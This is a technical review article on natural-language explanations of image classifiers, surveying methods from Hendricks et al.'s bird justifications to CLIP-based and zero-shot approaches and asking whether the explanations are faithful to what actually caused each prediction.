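# Natural-language explanations of image classifiers and whether they reflect what caused the prediction

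## What a textual explanation of a classifier claims

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed set, such as one of 200 bird species, without giving a reason. Since about 2016, researchers have built systems that add a reason in a phrase or sentence, such as "long neck and grey plumage" for the label "heron". Papers call this text a rationale, a natural language explanation (NLE) or a textual explanation. Such an explanation can correctly describe both the picture and herons in general even when the neck and plumage had almost no influence on the output.

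### From picture to label

A classifier works in two stages. An encoder, nowadays a deep neural network, takes in the pixels and turns them into a feature vector, the list of numbers by which the network represents the picture. The list can be long: the bird classifier behind *Generating Visual Explanations* by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) used 8,192 numbers to tell 200 species apart. A much smaller part, the classification head, then computes one raw score per class from the feature vector. This score is the logit. In most classifiers the head is a single linear layer, so the logit for class *c* is

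$$y_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$$

where *z* is the feature vector, *w_c* a list of weights that belongs to the class, and *b_c* a constant. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, treat each *w_c* as a prototype of its class: the more closely a picture's feature vector lines up with the heron weights, the higher the heron logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. A further formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

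There are no words in this chain, so any text about the classifier has to come from outside it. The training data had only pictures and labels, so the 4,000th number in the feature vector has no name. It may rise with grey feathers, ripples on water, or some mixture that English has no term for.

Many methods get their words from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. One turns a picture into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million pictures with accompanying texts, a dataset introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Training made the vectors of a picture and its own caption more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. The angle between a picture's vector and a phrase's vector therefore measures how well the phrase fits the picture.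 CLIP can also classify a picture without training on the labels in question, by comparing the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a heron" and "a photo of a goose" and choosing the closest. The classifier being explained has its own vectors, and connecting them to CLIP's requires a small learned map, called the aligner.

### What a heatmap leaves open

The older and more common kind of explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each region of the image by its importance for the output. The simplest method computes, for each pixel, how much the class logit would change if that pixel changed slightly, and shows large values in a bright colour.

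A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but not which property of those pixels mattered. *CRAFT* (2022) describes this as the difference between "where" and "what". *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three portraits that a classifier sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. The heatmap marks the eye region in all three. The paper's method, which traces importance through individual channels inside the network, linked the child's label to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest person's label to heavy wrinkles around the eyes and a large nose. For a woodpecker called the Northern Flicker, the heatmap highlights the black eye and the red stripe on the head, but does not show whether colour or shape mattered.

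Even a sharper heatmap could not separate concepts that occupy the same pixels. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gives the example of a golf ball, whose dimples and round shape overlap. People also do badly when they try to read concepts off heatmaps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether the pictured object or a caption written into the picture mattered more to the classifier. The experimenters had trained the classifiers in a way that told them the approximate answer. Participants were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) gives the weak link between pixel importance and meaningful concepts as the reason for its new method.

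Words can fill this gap because they can distinguish "dimples" from "round shape". But they can also be wrong in a new way. A gradient heatmap is computed from the classifier itself, whereas a sentence may come from a language model that had no access to the classifier.

### Three claims in one sentence

A hypothetical classifier has labels for birds including herons, geese and gulls, but none for cranes or other long-necked grey birds. Nearly every heron in its training photographs stood in water, so it learned to rely on the water. When given a photograph of a grey heron in a shallow lake, it outputs "heron", and an explanation system adds "long neck and grey plumage".

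A reader can take three claims from an explanation such as "This is a heron because it has a long neck and grey plumage." The first is that the bird in the image has these features. The second is that the features distinguish herons from the other classes. The third is that the features caused the classifier to predict "heron".

Anyone can check that the text is true of the image by looking at the photograph. The text also distinguishes a heron from the other labels on the list, but grey plumage and a long neck would do this less well if the list included "crane". Testing the causal claim requires an experiment. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original photograph has a heron logit of 9 and a goose logit of 5. An editor shortens the neck and paints the plumage brown without changing the lake, and the heron logit falls to 8.8. The editor then restores the bird and replaces the lake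 with a lawn. The heron logit drops to 3, the goose logit stays at 5, and the label changes to "goose". The label therefore depended on the water, which the text does not mention.

Other texts about the same photograph come apart differently.

| Text | True of the image | Distinctive of the class | Names a cause of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "long neck and grey plumage" | yes | yes | no |
| "standing in shallow water" | yes | no | yes |
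| "dagger-shaped bill", when reeds cover the bill | no | yes | no |
| "overcast sky" | yes | no | no |

A bird-watcher would give a lower score to the explanation that correctly states what caused the prediction, because geese and gulls also stand in water.

Hendricks and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first deep-learning system to justify visual classifications in sentences, asked for the two properties that the heron text has. They called them "image relevant" and "class relevant". Their example is the western grebe, a water bird. An ordinary caption might mention a large bird with a white neck and a black back in the water, which would do equally well for a Laysan albatross. Their preferred sentence mentions the grebe's red eye, which the albatross lacks. They were open about what they left out. They distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model reaches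 its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output, and they built a system for justification. Its sentences nonetheless contain the word "because", and a reader who has not seen the paper will probably hear a causal claim in it. (The caption that they rejected is, incidentally, the one that mentions water.)

Even work that aims for faithfulness can easily mistake a distinctive phrase for a causal one. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) points out that CLIP similarity is only correlational, because a phrase can match the picture whether or not the thing it describes caused the prediction. For a brambling, a kind of finch, two earlier methods that rank phrases by CLIP similarity produced "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", while the paper's own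 method produced "orange mottled plumage". Yamauchi and colleagues object that phrases like "birdseed" suit many birds and so do not explain the label, but this shows only that the phrases are not distinctive. If most bramblings in the training set were photographed at feeders, the seeds could still have raised the brambling logit, and finding out whether they did requires a measurement on the classifier. The case for "orange mottled plumage" therefore has to rest on the measurement that Yamauchi and colleagues propose.

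### What "cause" means here

As in the lake experiment, a feature named in an explanation is a cause of the prediction if changing it while holding the rest of the image fixed changes the output. This notion of cause requires no theory of how the network works inside, and it comes in degrees. Retouching the neck lowered the heron logit by 0.2, so the neck had some effect, but not enough to change the label. Measures of causal effect quantify such shifts.

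Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. A second classifier might output "heron" if an image contains either the bird's shape or the lake. Removing only the lake or altering only the bird's shape would then leave the label unchanged. Someone who ran only these two tests would conclude that neither feature matters, even though removing both would change the label.

Another confusion arises because "causal" has a different meaning in the literature on spurious cues. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, define these cues as features that predict the label in training but have no causal link to it. "Causal" here refers to what makes the label true, such as the body that makes a bird a heron. In an explanation of a classifier, it refers to what produced the output. If a classifier labels a bird a heron because the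 image shows a lake, the lake caused the output even though it doesn't make the bird a heron. An explanation that mentions only features that belong to herons would omit the lake, and so miss the kind of fault that people most want to find.

Such faults are easy to produce. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds, labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021). Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A classifier with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Roder and Schweighofer repeated the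 exercise and got 93.6% and 74.9%, using a different way of averaging. When they removed every training picture whose background did not match the bird, overall accuracy fell to 68.4% and accuracy on the worst combination to 33.4%. CLIP, which supplies the vocabulary of many explanations, did no better as a ready-made classifier, with 31.5% on its worst combination.

Waterbirds is an artificial case with two labels, and the heron example is even more extreme. Results for ordinary photographs are more mixed. Bersch and colleagues cut objects out of pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes, and put them on plain backgrounds. Accuracy dropped by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. When they erased the object and filled the hole with background, six representative models still identified the class correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Moving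 objects from closely related to unrelated backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9 to 19 points across 35 models. Predictions therefore depend mostly on the object and partly on the background. A text that names only parts of the bird is probably more often incomplete than wholly wrong, although these figures concern the whole object and don't show whether the neck, the bill or the outline mattered.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

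Two terms from research on language models have become standard for this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For an image classifier, "reasoning process" can only mean the parts of the computation that produced the output. By these definitions, the heron text is plausible but unfaithful.

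Jacovi and Goldberg single out systems that learn to write explanations from human examples. This training favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge may act on a convincing account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, even if that account is wrong about the model.

Their most consequential advice is about how to measure faithfulness. They argue that people should not rate it, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation, and people who do not understand it can only report whether the text sounds right. Comparison with human-written reference answers has the same defect, since it rewards the reasons a person would have had. Explanations can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words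 when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what the model did.

Textual explanations are easier to make fluent than plausible. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, write that texts achieve high plausibility easily but faithfulness only with difficulty, and they class image captions as plausible but unfaithful. Yet the ten people who rated explanations for their study gave the captioning system 4.17 out of 5 for fluency and only 2.08 for being convincing.

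Faithfulness has no agreed test. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers relied on several unproven assumptions. One popular test, erasure, deletes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. It assumes that the parts contribute independently, which is false for the classifier that accepts either bird or lake. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected every explanation to lose some information about the model, so they proposed asking how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the field as using different proxies, whose results can vary from one task or model to another.

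### One prediction or the whole classifier

An explanation can be local, concerning one prediction ("This photograph got the label 'heron' because of the water"), or global, concerning the classifier's general behaviour ("This classifier relies on water to recognise herons"). In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) handle the two separately. Their method, LIME, fits a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input. To explain the classifier as a whole, they show the user a varied selection of such cases.

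Neither kind of statement implies the other. A classifier that usually depends on water may still correctly label a heron on a lawn, in which case something else produced the label. Bersch and colleagues found a similar pattern in their averages, where accuracy fell as backgrounds became less related to the object but rose for a minority of backgrounds. Achtibat and colleagues make the same point about the inside of the network, where a list of the concepts a model has learned does not show which of them it used on a given picture. The Waterbirds accuracies are global evidence that the background matters to the classifier, but they do not establish why any one gull got its label.

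Researchers have tried to check textual explanations in different ways. Some compare the explanations with reasons that people wrote, or score how similar the text and image are. Others change the network's internal values or the image and observe the output. Some plant a rule in a classifier to see whether an explanation method finds it. Others swap the descriptions in classifiers that decide by matching images to text. Vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words, can explain their own answers, and those explanations need separate tests. Other studies observe what people do with the explanations they receive.

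## Explanations learned from human-written reasons

The first deep-learning systems to explain image classifiers in sentences learned from texts that people had written about pictures. Researchers trained a generator to write similar texts, then gave it a new picture and the classifier's label. Later systems followed the approach that Hendricks and colleagues used in their 2016 system, which explained bird classifications.

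### The bird system

The photographs come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 North American bird species. An earlier project had gathered five sentences for each picture from people who described the bird in detail. Hendricks and colleagues stress that nobody had asked these people why the bird belonged to its species.

To explain a prediction, the system runs a bird classifier with 84% accuracy and keeps its feature vector and predicted label. The generator is a pair of stacked LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time. The first takes in the previous word. The second combines the first's output with the feature vector and a vector for the predicted species, then outputs a probability for each possible next word. The system draws a word according to these probabilities, feeds it back in, and repeats until it draws an end-of-sentence marker. Finally, a template adds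 "This is a western grebe because" to the front, so the generator itself writes only a description of a bird.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{0:t}, I, C)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\left[\,p(C\mid\tilde w)\,\right]$$

Here *I* is the image, *C* the species, *w* the words of a human-written sentence and *N* the number of examples in a batch. (The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, but minimising it makes sense only with one.) The first term falls when the generator gives a high probability to each word the person wrote, which should keep the text close to the picture. For the second term, the generator writes its own sentence *w̃*, and a separate classifier that sees only the sentence estimates the probability of the correct species. That probability is the reward, and λ sets its weight.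 "This is a white bird with grey wings" fits many species and gets a low reward, while a sentence that mentions a rare red eye gets a higher one. Drawing words at random breaks the usual gradient calculation, so the system uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning technique that raises the probability of a sampled sentence in proportion to its reward.

Neither term contains a logit or any of the classifier's class weights. During training, *C* is the true species, so the classifier's own labels are not used either. In use, the classifier supplies a feature vector and a label, and the generator applies its own learned weights to them. Suppose the hypothetical heron classifier that relies on water shares its encoder with a second classifier, whose head relies on the neck. Both output "heron" for the bird in the lake, so the generator receives the same input from both. It is equally likely to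 write "long neck and grey plumage" for either classifier, although the neck matters to only one of them.

### What the bird experiments found

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with four reduced versions. They used two automatic scores to measure how well each generated sentence matched the human sentences for the same picture. METEOR matches single words and accepts synonyms, while CIDEr compares short word sequences and gives more weight to unusual ones. They also calculated a class rank by comparing each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species and recording the rank of the correct species, where 1 is best. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five versions on 91 pictures.

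| Version | Generator's input | Trained with class reward | METEOR | CIDEr | Class rank (1–200) | Bird watchers' rank (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | label | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Description | picture | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Picture and label | both | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Picture with reward | picture | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
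| Full system | both | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full system came first on every measure, but the definition version matters more for the question of causes. It receives only the label, not the picture, and writes the same sentence for every bird of a species, so it cannot report what was special about one prediction. It still beat the description version on the two scores meant to measure fit to the picture, which Hendricks and colleagues call surprising. The bird watchers also ranked it second. (The paper's text gives second place to the description version, but its figures don't support this.) With two raters and a spread from 2.78 to 3.22, the exact order matters little, but the definition version came close to the full system.

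Hendricks and colleagues informally tested the link between label and text by keeping a photograph fixed and giving the generator the wrong species. With the label "painted bunting", a very colourful bird, the sentences for a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole mentioned colours that the pictures do not show. This intervention shows that the label influences the sentence, but an explanation should describe what influenced the label. A reader of "because it has a red belly" understands that the belly led to the label.

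### A critic that checks phrases

A generator that has the label can list features typical of the species, such as the painted bunting's colours, even if the picture doesn't show them. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to filter out such phrases with a second network, the phrase-critic.

Their system draws 100 candidate sentences from the 2016 generator and splits each into phrases such as "red beak". An existing localisation model, trained on other photographs, finds the image region that best fits each phrase and scores the fit. These raw scores are hard to compare. For example, a correct "yellow belly" may score lower than a correct "yellow eye" because a belly has vaguer edges. The critic turns all the phrases, regions and scores into a single number for the sentence.

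The critic learns from pairs of sentences in which one is true of the picture and the other has details changed, for example "black head" in place of "red head". Training pushes the true sentence's score at least one point above the false one's. The system discards candidate sentences that the generator gives a very low probability, then picks the remaining one with the highest critic score.

Crowd workers checked the results on 2,000 test pictures. The share of correct phrases rose only slightly, from 76.64% to 77.96%. The share of sentences in which every phrase was correct rose from 52.10% to 61.97%, or from 51.49% to 59.67% according to the paper's running text. Either way, about two in five sentences still contained an incorrect phrase. For example, the critic accepted "red beak" for a bird with a black beak because the bird was holding a red fruit in it.

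The critic checks whether the text is true of the image by comparing words with picture regions. It has no access to the classifier's logits, so a true phrase can easily pass even if it had no effect on the prediction. The system also produces sentences that sound more like causal claims, such as that a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill. It finds the missing attribute by taking attributes from a similar-looking bird of the other species and keeping the one with the lowest critic score on the present picture. Hendricks and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, but they didn't test whether giving the auklet a long flat bill would change its label.

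### Writing a reason and pointing to a region

The bird sentences were written as descriptions and later reused as explanations. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, collected sentences that people had written as reasons. VQA-X covers 32,886 pairs of questions and answers about photographs. ACT-X, which is closer to ordinary classification, covers 18,030 photographs of people engaged in 397 activities. For ACT-X, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", with the correct activity already filled in. They explained how a person recognises activities such as juggling or lawn-mowing, without reference to any model's prediction.

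The accompanying model, PJ-X, has an answering part and an explaining part. The answering part computes an attention map, a 14-by-14 grid of weights that sets how much each area of the picture contributes to the answer. Once the answer is fixed, the explaining part uses it, the picture and the question (if there is one) to compute a second attention map. An LSTM generates the reason from the features that this second map selects. On ACT-X, judges found 38.2% of the generated texts at least as good as the human one when the model was trained on reasons, compared with 22.9% when the same model was trained on descriptions.

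PJ-X has one map for its answer and another for its explanation, so the evidence for each can be compared. Park and colleagues had people mark the regions that justify each answer, then calculated the rank correlation between each map and the human marks across grid cells. On VQA-X, the correlation was 0.34 for the explaining map and 0.22 for the answering map. On ACT-X, it was 0.39 for the explaining map and 0.01 for the answering map.

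The paper presents these figures as a success because learning to write reasons improved the pointing. They also give a reason to doubt that the explanations were faithful. On ACT-X, the explanation's attention map resembled the human markings of evidence, while the classifier's map was unrelated to them, so the two maps cannot have resembled each other much. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what drove an output, so the figures do not prove that the texts were wrong.

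In *Attentive Explanations*, an earlier version of the paper, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) wrote that the model may attend to different evidence when it makes a decision and when it justifies it, and that its text may not directly reflect the decision process. In their skiing example, the attention map for the answer highlights the skis and legs, while the map for the explanation highlights other things that the sentence mentions.

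Park and colleagues also looked at explanations of wrong answers. When the model mislabelled an activity as "vacuuming", the text justified vacuuming and the map highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner. They count this as consistency between the two parts. But some consistency is guaranteed because the explaining part receives the answer as input, just as the bird generator received "painted bunting".

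### Answer and reason in one sequence

Another remedy is to use one model to both answer and explain. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, objected that earlier systems used independent models for the two tasks, which disconnected the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer. Their system encodes the image with CLIP, and a small version of the language model GPT-2 then writes the answer and explanation as one sequence, such as "skydiving because he is in the air with a parachute". Training uses a single objective for the whole sequence, predicting each next word. They describe the resulting explanation as "intrinsic" and connected to the reasoning process that led to the answer.

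The argument supports only a weaker claim. The model generates text from left to right and produces the answer "skydiving" before any word of the reason, so the reason cannot have contributed to the answer. Both could draw on the same evidence because they are computed with the same weights, but the training objective doesn't require this. The loss only compares the model's words with an annotator's.

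The model's errors show how loose the connection between its answers and explanations can be. Asked whether it was raining in one picture, it answered no "because the ground is wet and the sky is grey". Asked whether it was daytime, it answered yes because a man was standing in front of a kitchen stove. Sammani and colleagues report wrong answers with correct explanations, and the reverse. They suspected that training gave the answer no more weight than any other word, and tried several remedies, including heavier penalties for wrong answer words, but none helped.

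They also devised two automatic tests of the explanations. In the first, called explain-predict, a separate language model tries to recover the answer from the question and the reason. For example, "It has a long neck and black spots" should lead it to "giraffe". On ACT-X it recovered the answer from 48.14% of the generated reasons and 65.09% of the human ones, and on VQA-X the figures were 77.82% and 86.35%. The test measures whether the text is distinctive enough of the class for a reader to infer the label, so "long neck and grey plumage" would do well for the heron in the lake.

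The second test, the retrieval-based attack, collects similar pictures and measures how similar their generated explanations are, on the assumption that repetition comes from biases in the training data. On ACT-X, the similarity was 63.78 for the five nearest pictures and 48.19 for the fifteen nearest, on a scale where identical sentences score 100. However, repetition is an ambiguous sign, because a classifier that relies on water to identify every heron should get the same explanation every time.

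Wojciechowski and colleagues tested NLX-GPT more directly by using it to explain the predictions of a separate classifier, a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They compared it with a captioning system and with their own method, which builds its text from the classifier's most influential internal units. Annotators covered the parts of the image that each text described as the reason for the prediction, up to half the area. The classifier's label then changed in 60% of cases for NLX-GPT, 50% for the captions and 88% for the researchers' method. In another experiment, annotators used the text to choose up to five internal units from a list that briefly described each one, and the researchers switched those units off. The label changed in 19% of cases for NLX-GPT, 20% for the captions and 66% for the researchers' method.

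By this measure, a generator trained on human reasons revealed no more about the classifier's interior than a caption did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NLX-GPT, because it was built to answer questions about pictures and because the rival method composes its sentences from the same unit descriptions that appeared on the annotators' list. The second reason does not affect the near tie between NLX-GPT and the captions, since neither system used those descriptions.

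### What the scores measure

Supervised generators improved quickly on the standard scores. On ACT-X, judges found 38.2% of PJ-X's explanations at least as good as the human reason, compared with 89.0% of NLX-GPT's. Whether these gains show that the explanations became far more accurate depends on what the judges and the metrics were comparing.

Word-overlap scores such as BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr are higher when a generated explanation shares more words with an annotator's, but two good explanations may share few words. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, a benchmark for generated explanations, give the example of a picture with the question "Is the girl happy?" One annotator might answer yes because of her broad smile, and another because her team has just scored. The benchmark therefore uses human ratings as the gold standard. Raters see the picture and the question and say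 whether the explanation justifies the answer, with four options from "yes" to "no" that count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

The rating solves the wording problem, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human raters still applies, because raters can judge whether the smile supports "yes" but not whether it caused the model to answer "yes". The field's use of "ground truth" for the annotators' sentences obscures this limitation. *Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations* (2022) uses the term in its title. In this sense, a ground-truth level explanation is one that matches what a person would have written about the correct answer.

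A generator can get a respectable score even without the picture. Sammani and colleagues reprint results from the e-ViL benchmark for a baseline that receives only the question and the answer. On VQA-X, its BLEU-4 score, which compares sequences of up to four words, was 17.3. An earlier system that also used the picture scored 17.4, although stronger ones reached 23 and NLX-GPT 28.5. On e-SNLI-VE, where the task is to decide whether a picture supports a statement, the baseline scored 9.5 and the best system in the original benchmark 9.6. Kayser and colleagues had noticed that people could guess many VQA-X reasons from the answer alone. If the answer is that a woman is "surfing", a likely reason is "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard". If a generator can score this well without the picture or the model's workings, the score is not evidence of what the model used.

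The benchmark also penalizes faithful explanations of wrong answers. Kayser and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that an explanation of a wrong answer is always false, and their overall score gives it zero. Suppose the water-dependent classifier labels a heron on a lawn "goose", and a system explains that the bird is standing on grass. The grass might have caused the error, and someone trying to repair the classifier would want to know that.

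One attempt to select for faithfulness shows that human ratings barely reflect it. According to Sammani and colleagues, Wu and Mooney's 2018 system discarded human reasons whose heatmap did not match the heatmap for the predicted answer, so the generator learned only from reasons that fitted the model's evidence. Raters on VQA-X gave this system 63.2 and PJ-X 65.4. The two systems also differ in other ways, but the filter brought no visible gain in human ratings, the measure the field trusts most.

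### The case for justification

The early papers mostly set out to justify decisions, so it would be unfair to present all this as exposing a false claim. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished justification from introspection, arguing that a person without detailed knowledge of computer vision can use a mention of red eyes but not a report that some internal filter had a high activation. They kept the same aim in 2018 and called their sentences "rationalizations". Park and colleagues added that people explain their decisions well even though their explanations do not always match their initial reasoning.

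A justification can be useful regardless of what the classifier relied on. Hearing about the red eye helps someone learn to tell a western grebe from an albatross. Users can also check the justification against the picture. If it mentions a red eye but the bird's eye is brown, the grebe label looks doubtful.

Park and colleagues showed people a picture, the correct answer and the model's explanation, hid the model's answer, and asked whether the model had been right. On ACT-X, their accuracy rose from 51.5% without an explanation to 80.5% with one, and on VQA-X from 57.5% to 70.0%. Part of the gain probably comes from explanations that reveal the hidden answer. If the correct activity is mowing the lawn and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, anyone can tell that the model was wrong without learning what caused the error.

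The defence covers teaching and checking labels, but not using such sentences to find out whether a classifier relies on the right things. For that purpose, the aim of winning trust becomes a problem. Hendricks and colleagues mention as an advantage that users are more likely to trust systems that justify their predictions. For the heron in the lake, the correct label and good justification give the user confidence in a classifier that will fail when a heron is on a lawn. Experiments with users are needed to find out whether generated reasons mislead readers with a lot at stake, such as clinicians.

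### Supervised generators today

*Uni-NLX* (2023), by Sammani and Deligiannis, combined seven explanation tasks in one model. It also added 144,000 explanations for ImageNet categories, derived with large language models, so part of the training data no longer came directly from people looking at pictures. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a user study, still used PJ-X, NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX as its explanation systems.

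Two of the people who built NLX-GPT have since criticized this approach. In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) call existing generators unfaithful, arguing that training on annotated reasons makes the explanations reflect "what annotators desire". They add that these models take shortcuts that can leave an explanation meaningless despite record scores. However, their survey of earlier work still credits NLX-GPT with aligning the reasoning behind explanation and prediction. Their new method doesn't use human-written reasons, and neither does the one Yamauchi and colleagues proposed in 2026.

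When the task is to explain a separate classifier, supervised generators now serve mainly as baselines. Vision-language models use the same format, writing answers and reasons in a single stream of text. Some of them write the reasons before the answer rather than after it, so that the reasons can at least influence the answer. Sammani and Deligiannis cite Multimodal-CoT, a 2023 system, as an example.

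## Translating a classifier's features into words by similarity

Since 2023, several methods have stopped using human-written reasons. They leave the classifier unchanged and fit a small map that connects its feature vectors with text vectors. They can then score any phrase by how well it matches an image's features, usually using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The explanation is either the highest-scoring phrases or a sentence written to score well.

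### Fitting the features to CLIP

The simplest of these methods is Text-To-Concept, which Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues published in 2023. It carries the classifier's features over into CLIP's space, where they can be compared with text, by means of an affine aligner:

$$h(z) = Wz + b$$

Here *z* is the classifier's feature vector, and *W* and *b* are numbers to be fitted (*W* has nothing to do with the class weights). Both encoders process the same pictures, and least squares picks the *W* and *b* that minimise the average of

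$$\lVert Wz + b - E(x)\rVert^2$$

where *E(x)* is CLIP's vector for the picture *x*. The fit needs no labels or captions. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, follow the original recipe and use 20% of ImageNet's training pictures, about a quarter of a million. To explain a prediction, the method compares *h(z)* with CLIP's vectors for a concept bank, which is a list of candidate descriptions, and returns the closest. The evidence for the aligner, as Yamauchi and colleagues describe it, is that CLIP's text encoder can classify the mapped features by comparing them with class names.

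The aligner's target is CLIP's own vector for the picture, so if *h(z)* matched it perfectly, every classifier would get the same explanation. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2026), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that the method in practice interprets CLIP. This is accurate only if the fit is perfect, since a real aligner can use only information that is in *z*.

 

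Regression can also introduce concepts that the classifier's features don't encode. Suppose the features encode only a heron's shape, and most herons in the pictures used to fit the regression stand in water. The predicted CLIP vector for any heron will then partly represent water, so "standing in water" ranks higher in the list even though neither the encoder nor the head detected water.

Text-To-Concept's best-known failure was returning "cushions" for a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat". Yamauchi and colleagues' system, TEXTER, first isolates the features that contributed to the classifier's output, and it returned "whisker spots" for the same photograph. In pictures with several objects, Text-To-Concept gave "sedan shape" for the label "person" and "light sensor" for "TV monitor".

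These results follow from the formula. Because *h(z)* contains no class weights, the method gives each picture one ranking, whichever label is in question. For the pictures with several objects, Yamauchi and colleagues retrained the classification layers on new labels and left the encoders unchanged, so each picture's mapped vector stayed exactly the same even though the weights that produced the labels were new. As with the brambling's birdseed, the ranking can't show whether the cushions were relevant, though Yamauchi and colleagues assume they were not.

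### Counting words in sampled sentences

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) sends the classifier's features to a language model instead of CLIP. The classifier is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into 576 patches and represents each patch, plus one extra token, by 768 numbers. A three-layer translator turns all 443,136 numbers into input for a frozen BERT language model. Training compares the sentences BERT produces with human-written captions, using 14 million picture-text pairs, many of them from the web. It does not require human-written reasons for the classifier's predictions.

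To explain a picture, TExplain samples 1,000 sentences of 20 to 30 words, drops the rare words and shows the frequent ones as a word cloud. Taghanaki and colleagues expect the counting to reduce hallucination, because an invented detail should not recur in most of the sentences. This works for random errors, but if the language model often adds "water" when it mentions a bird, the word will recur and stay in the cloud.

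In a standard vision transformer, the classification head takes only the extra token as input. If this classifier follows that design, the translator can describe details from the other 576 tokens that never reach the logits.

The paper reports three "faithfulness tests". In the first, the classifier kept its label for some pictures after the object was hidden, which is good evidence that the background was enough for the label. TExplain's words for a steam locomotive included "smoke", "train" and "track". These words are only a guess at which part of the background was responsible, since nobody removed the smoke or the track to check. In the second test, people judged whether the words matched the picture and the predicted label, which measures plausibility. The third test doesn't involve a classifier. It applies TExplain to the internal vectors of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and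 compares the output with captions of the generated pictures. The average cosine similarity across 26 categories was 0.845, so TExplain can describe what a vector contains.

On the Waterbirds dataset, the word clouds for waterbirds gave "water" more weight than "bird" in the training set, while the two words were more balanced in the test set. But the pictures differ in the same way, so an ordinary captioning system would have found the same shift.

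Taghanaki and colleagues used the words to try to repair the classifier. They picked out the training pictures whose top word was not "bird", just over a quarter of the total, masked the region that matched the word, and trained the classifier further on the masked pictures. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 89.8% to 95.6%, averaged over three runs. Random masking gave 91.7%, and an earlier method that masked every picture gave 95.2%. The words evidently helped to find useful pictures to mask. The size of the gain is uncertain, though, because the original classifier's results had a spread of eight points between runs. The experiment also doesn't show that the word cloud for any one picture correctly explained that prediction.

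### From class names to class weights

*Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, a 2025 paper by Sammani and Deligiannis, maps in the opposite direction, from text to classifier weights. Every class in an ImageNet classifier has a name and a list of weights. A text encoder trained without pictures turns "an image of a tench" into a vector, and a small network learns to turn that vector into the tench weights. The network trains on 1,000 such pairs in about ten seconds.

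Once fitted, the network produces weights for any text. The phrase "a freshwater fish" gets weights as if it were class number 1,001. The cosine similarity between those weights and *z* is the logit this extra class would receive, apart from the scaling and the constant. This is closer to how the classifier computes its logits than a comparison in CLIP's space is. It still doesn't measure how much the freshwater look of the picture added to the tench logit, because "fish" and "tench" can both score highly when both fit the picture.

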